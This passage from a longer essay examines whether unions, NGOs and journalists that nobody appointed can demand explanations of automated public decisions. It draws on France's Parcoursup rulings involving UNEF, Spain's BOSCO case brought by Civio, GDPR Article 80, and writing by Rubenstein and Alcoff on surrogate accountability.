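Unions, campaign groups and reporters often seek explanations for people who never asked them to and may not have heard of them. Many of the Dutch parents had a lawyer acting for them, for example, but none of them appointed the journalists who reported on the tax authority. Such groups aren't proxies, because the affected people didn't choose them, and they usually aren't overseers, because they have no official power to investigate. Courts in France and Spain have had to decide whether such groups can get an explanation.

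### A union that hadn't applied

French school-leavers apply to university through a national website called Parcoursup. If a course that normally admits everyone has more applicants than places, a committee at the university assesses the applicants, and some committees use software to help. After the university decides, a 2018 law allows an applicant to ask for the criteria and educational reasons behind the decision.

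In June 2018 the student union UNEF asked the University of the Antilles for its algorithm and source code. The university refused, but in February 2019 a court in Guadeloupe ordered it to hand them over. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the order that June. According to AEF info's *une université peut ne pas communiquer à un tiers les règles* (2019), it held that the law required universities to inform only applicants who asked, and UNEF wasn't an applicant. By then, a March 2019 decree already required universities to publish their general criteria, and they could choose to publish more.

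This ruling treats the explanation as belonging to the applicant, but parliament had restricted access to keep the committees' deliberations secret so that they could decide independently, not for the applicants' sake. UNEF's lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, called this reason a decoy in AEF info's *QPC Parcoursup* (2020), because defining an algorithm isn't part of deliberating. His argument seems right if a committee decides to count maths double before discussing any applicants. It is less clear if the committee later drops that rule because it would exclude a student everyone wants to admit.

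UNEF could have asked applicants to pass on what universities told them. But it would have needed many willing applicants to compare hundreds of courses, and none of them could ask universities for an explanation until they had received their decisions.

### What society may ask

UNEF then challenged the law itself before the Conseil constitutionnel, which decides whether French laws are constitutional. UNEF relied on Article 15 of the Declaration of Human and Civic Rights of 1789, which gives society "the right to ask a public official for an accounting of his administration".

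In *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020), the Conseil constitutionnel accepted most of the arguments for a law limiting access to universities' admissions criteria. Secrecy protected the admissions committees' independence, and no university could decide on an application by algorithm alone. Applicants could also see the general criteria before applying and ask for the specific ones after a refusal. But nobody else had this access, and continuing to withhold the criteria after the year's admissions were over would restrict the public's right of access more than protecting the committees' secrecy could justify. Each university must therefore publish the criteria it used and state how far it relied on algorithms, while protecting applicants' privacy.

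Both sides claimed victory. UNEF hailed the end of opacity in its press release, UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020), while the higher education ministry welcomed a decision that upheld the system in its own release, MESRI's *Parcoursup* (2020). UNEF also said that universities would have to make their algorithms public, which overstates what the judges required. Universities can wait until admissions are over to publish their reports, so the reports are more useful to next year's applicants than to this year's.

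UNEF won access to the criteria as a member of the public, without having to show that it represented applicants. Anyone can read the same reports. The Conseil constitutionnel was stricter about who could join the case. It turned away a university researcher and a lawyers' union because neither had a "special interest" in the matter, but heard a union of secondary-school pupils, a federation of parents and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net.

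### A red flag without reasons

In Spain, vulnerable households can get a discount on their electricity bills. A household applies to an electricity company, which enters the household's details into a government program called BOSCO. The program checks them against official records to determine whether the household qualifies, and the company has to follow the result. BOSCO provides a reason when it can't carry out the check, but not when it finds that a household doesn't qualify.

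In September 2018 Civio, a non-profit that investigates public bodies and publishes journalism about them, asked the ministry for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property. Civio said the released documents revealed errors that excluded people entitled to the discount. It alleged that BOSCO rejected widows who qualified and required large families to give a form of consent that the rules didn't call for. It wanted the code so that it could check for other errors.

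Two courts ruled against Civio. The first, in December 2021, thought the same documents showed that BOSCO worked correctly. It added that a refused household could challenge the decision, and that the decision's lawfulness depended on the regulations, not the software. The second, in April 2024, relied on intellectual property and on a government expert's warning that hackers could study the code for weaknesses. They might then reach connected records, including tax data and information about disabilities or domestic violence. According to Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), the courts also ordered Civio to pay €3,500 in costs.

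The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) reversed both decisions in September 2025. Its *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) accepts that copyright covers the code and that releasing it carries some risk, but holds that the lower courts should have weighed these against the public interest. Copyright mainly rewards creators and lets them recover their costs, which matters much less when a government writes a program for its own use. Releasing any program's code makes its weaknesses more dangerous, so if that alone justified a refusal, every request for code could be refused. Outside scrutiny might also make BOSCO safer, and Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

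The judges gave particular weight to the people BOSCO refuses, who get no reasons and so find it hard to complain. The program also repeats any mistake automatically. There was also no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly. The judges concluded that a description of what BOSCO was supposed to do wasn't enough, because only the code would show whether it followed the regulations.

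The judges also called Civio a social watchdog, a status that the European Court of Human Rights gives to journalists, campaign groups, researchers and bloggers who help to monitor those in power. Civio didn't need this status to make its request, because Spanish law lets anyone ask for public information without giving a reason. The status only strengthened Civio's case when the judges weighed the competing interests.

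### What the widow gets

A widow refused by BOSCO can't learn why from Civio's victory, because the code contains the rules but nobody's personal data. To explain her refusal, someone would have to run those rules on the details the company entered and the records BOSCO found. Spain's data protection agency decided in 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions about individuals, so she may have her own right to an explanation, as CK did in Austria. She would have to ask for it herself or get someone to ask for her.

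Still, Civio could find a mistake in the rules that had affected her and, if it was free to do so, tell her about it. The Tribunal Supremo suggested that the ministry could reduce the risk of misuse by banning Civio from distributing the code or by imposing a duty of confidentiality. A ban on distributing the code would do her little harm. But if Civio had to keep everything it learned confidential, it would, much like a special advocate, know what was wrong with her refusal but be unable to tell her.

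Civio reports that, despite winning, it was still waiting at the end of 2025 for the ministry to hand over the code.

### Suing without a client

Civio and UNEF relied on the public's right to information held by public bodies, which usually does not cover banks or phone companies. Article 80 of the GDPR offers another route for non-profit organisations that have aims in the public interest and work on data protection.

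Under the first paragraph, a person can authorise such an organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court for her, and to claim compensation for her if national law allows. The organisation then acts as her proxy, much like the claimant's adviser. Under the second paragraph, a country may let these organisations complain and sue without anyone's authorisation if they think a company has violated people's rights. They can't claim compensation this way, so an organisation that nobody appointed can't bargain away someone else's compensation.

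The EU's Court of Justice considered Article 80(2) of the GDPR in *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022), case C-319/20. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations had sued Meta over free games on Facebook, although no user had asked it to. By starting a game, users let its maker collect their data and post their scores and other information on their behalf. The court held that EU law allowed Germany to permit the case. The federation didn't have to prove that anyone had suffered harm or name an affected user, since identifying a group of affected people could be enough. In a second ruling on the same dispute, in 2024, the court held that such a case can rest on a company's failure to tell people clearly why it is collecting their data and who will receive them.

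Article 80 lets an organisation enforce a duty to explain without receiving the explanation itself. Suppose a lender sends refused customers a letter saying only that they "did not meet our criteria". In a country that has adopted the article's second paragraph, a consumer group might get a court to order the lender to send those customers proper explanations. The group wouldn't see anyone's file, and customers who didn't want to know the reasons could leave the explanations unread.

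### Second-best accountability

In *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein describes "surrogate accountability", in which a third party holds the powerful to account in place of people who can't do it themselves. She argues that people normally hold someone to account by setting standards, finding out whether they were met, and imposing a sanction if not. A surrogate may take over any of these steps. Rubenstein thinks this is worth having while some people are too weak to sanction those with power over them, but usually worse than having them hold the powerful to account themselves.

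BOSCO fits this description well. Few people who need help with their electricity bills would spend six years in litigation and risk €3,500 in costs to see its code. (The Supreme Court ordered each side to bear its own costs.) If Civio had needed the applicants' permission, probably nobody would have seen the code.

A surrogate probably needs less permission to find facts than to set standards. Civio wanted to compare BOSCO with existing government regulations, and a widow who qualifies under them has no obvious reason to object. UNEF also wanted to see the criteria, but it disputed the standard as well. UNEF's *Bataille contre la sélection* (2019) announces the Conseil d'État hearing as part of a battle against selection. Some applicants surely think universities should select students, and UNEF can't speak for them on that point just because they would all like to see the criteria.

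### Who can tell them to stop

The philosopher Linda Alcoff's essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) begins with Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. A group of Native writers asked Cameron to move over because her books were making it harder for people to hear them, and she agreed. The writers hadn't chosen her and couldn't vote to remove her, but they could object in public.

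Alcoff thinks people may sometimes speak for others, because speaking only for themselves would often mean abandoning those whom nobody hears. She wants speakers to question why they feel the need to speak, consider how their own position affects what they say, remain answerable for it, and examine its effects on the people concerned. Where possible, she wants them to speak with those people instead of for them.

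UNEF and Civio do rather poorly if they are judged by whether the people they act for chose them. UNEF's members can replace its leaders, but most Parcoursup applicants are still at school and have had no chance to join. Civio has a board of trustees and depends partly on donors, who can stop giving, but a household that BOSCO has refused has no such influence over it. Workers' representatives under the Platform Work Directive, and the elected politicians to whom Lazar would entrust secret explanations, at least answer to some of the people they act for.

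UNEF could compare criteria across universities, which no single applicant could easily do, and Civio had the skill to read BOSCO's specification. But neither organisation knew much about individual applicants' circumstances. Civio might not realise that a rule was harmful until a widow told it which documents she could not get.

An uninvited group can most easily make up for its lack of a mandate by reporting back. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* makes the documents from the BOSCO case available, which lets anyone check Civio's claims, including someone who thinks it misread the specification. Civio also publishes a yearly report on its work and spending. It maintains an online tool about the electricity discount, which is much more likely than the court papers to help a widow who was refused the discount.

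### When their interests part

A widow who wants her discount before winter might be satisfied if the ministry quietly corrected her case, but Civio would still want the code and a precedent. That persistence can be an advantage. The Australian government avoided an early ruling on Robodebt by cancelling Madeleine Masterton's debt, but it couldn't have done this to a group that owed nothing. Civio's case could help the next widow without harming the first, as long as her payments don't have to wait for it to finish.

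Publishing the truth can also hurt some of the people a group is trying to help. Suppose the code shows that BOSCO wrongly refused 3,000 widows and wrongly accepted 2,000 families whose incomes were slightly too high. Correcting both mistakes would give the widows their discounts and take discounts away from the families. Civio could reasonably publish both, since the families have no right to a discount that the rules don't give them. But it could hardly claim to be acting for those families, and it ought to acknowledge that.

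Conflicts are harder to avoid in university admissions because applicants compete for the same places. Le Café pédagogique's *Parcoursup* (2020) reports that the system has made it harder for students with vocational and technological qualifications to get into higher education. If UNEF persuades a course to drop a criterion that counts against these students, some of them will take places that would have gone to other applicants. The union may be right to ask for this to make the system fairer, but it wouldn't be arguing on behalf of every applicant.

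For these reasons, a group that nobody appointed has a much better claim to an explanation of how a system works than to an explanation of one person's decision. Everyone has an interest in whether BOSCO follows the law, so a widow who objects to Civio's request for the code can't veto it. But she should be able to veto a request for her own file, even from a journalist trying to expose a scandal. The file might reveal her income, her illness or who lives with her, and she may prefer to leave a refusal unexplained than see these details in a newspaper.

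A group that demands an explanation without being asked should not be able to give up anything on an affected person's behalf. If Civio had dropped its case in return for a corrected version of BOSCO, it would have given up only its own request. A widow whom BOSCO refused in 2018 could still have asked why and claimed the discounts she had missed.
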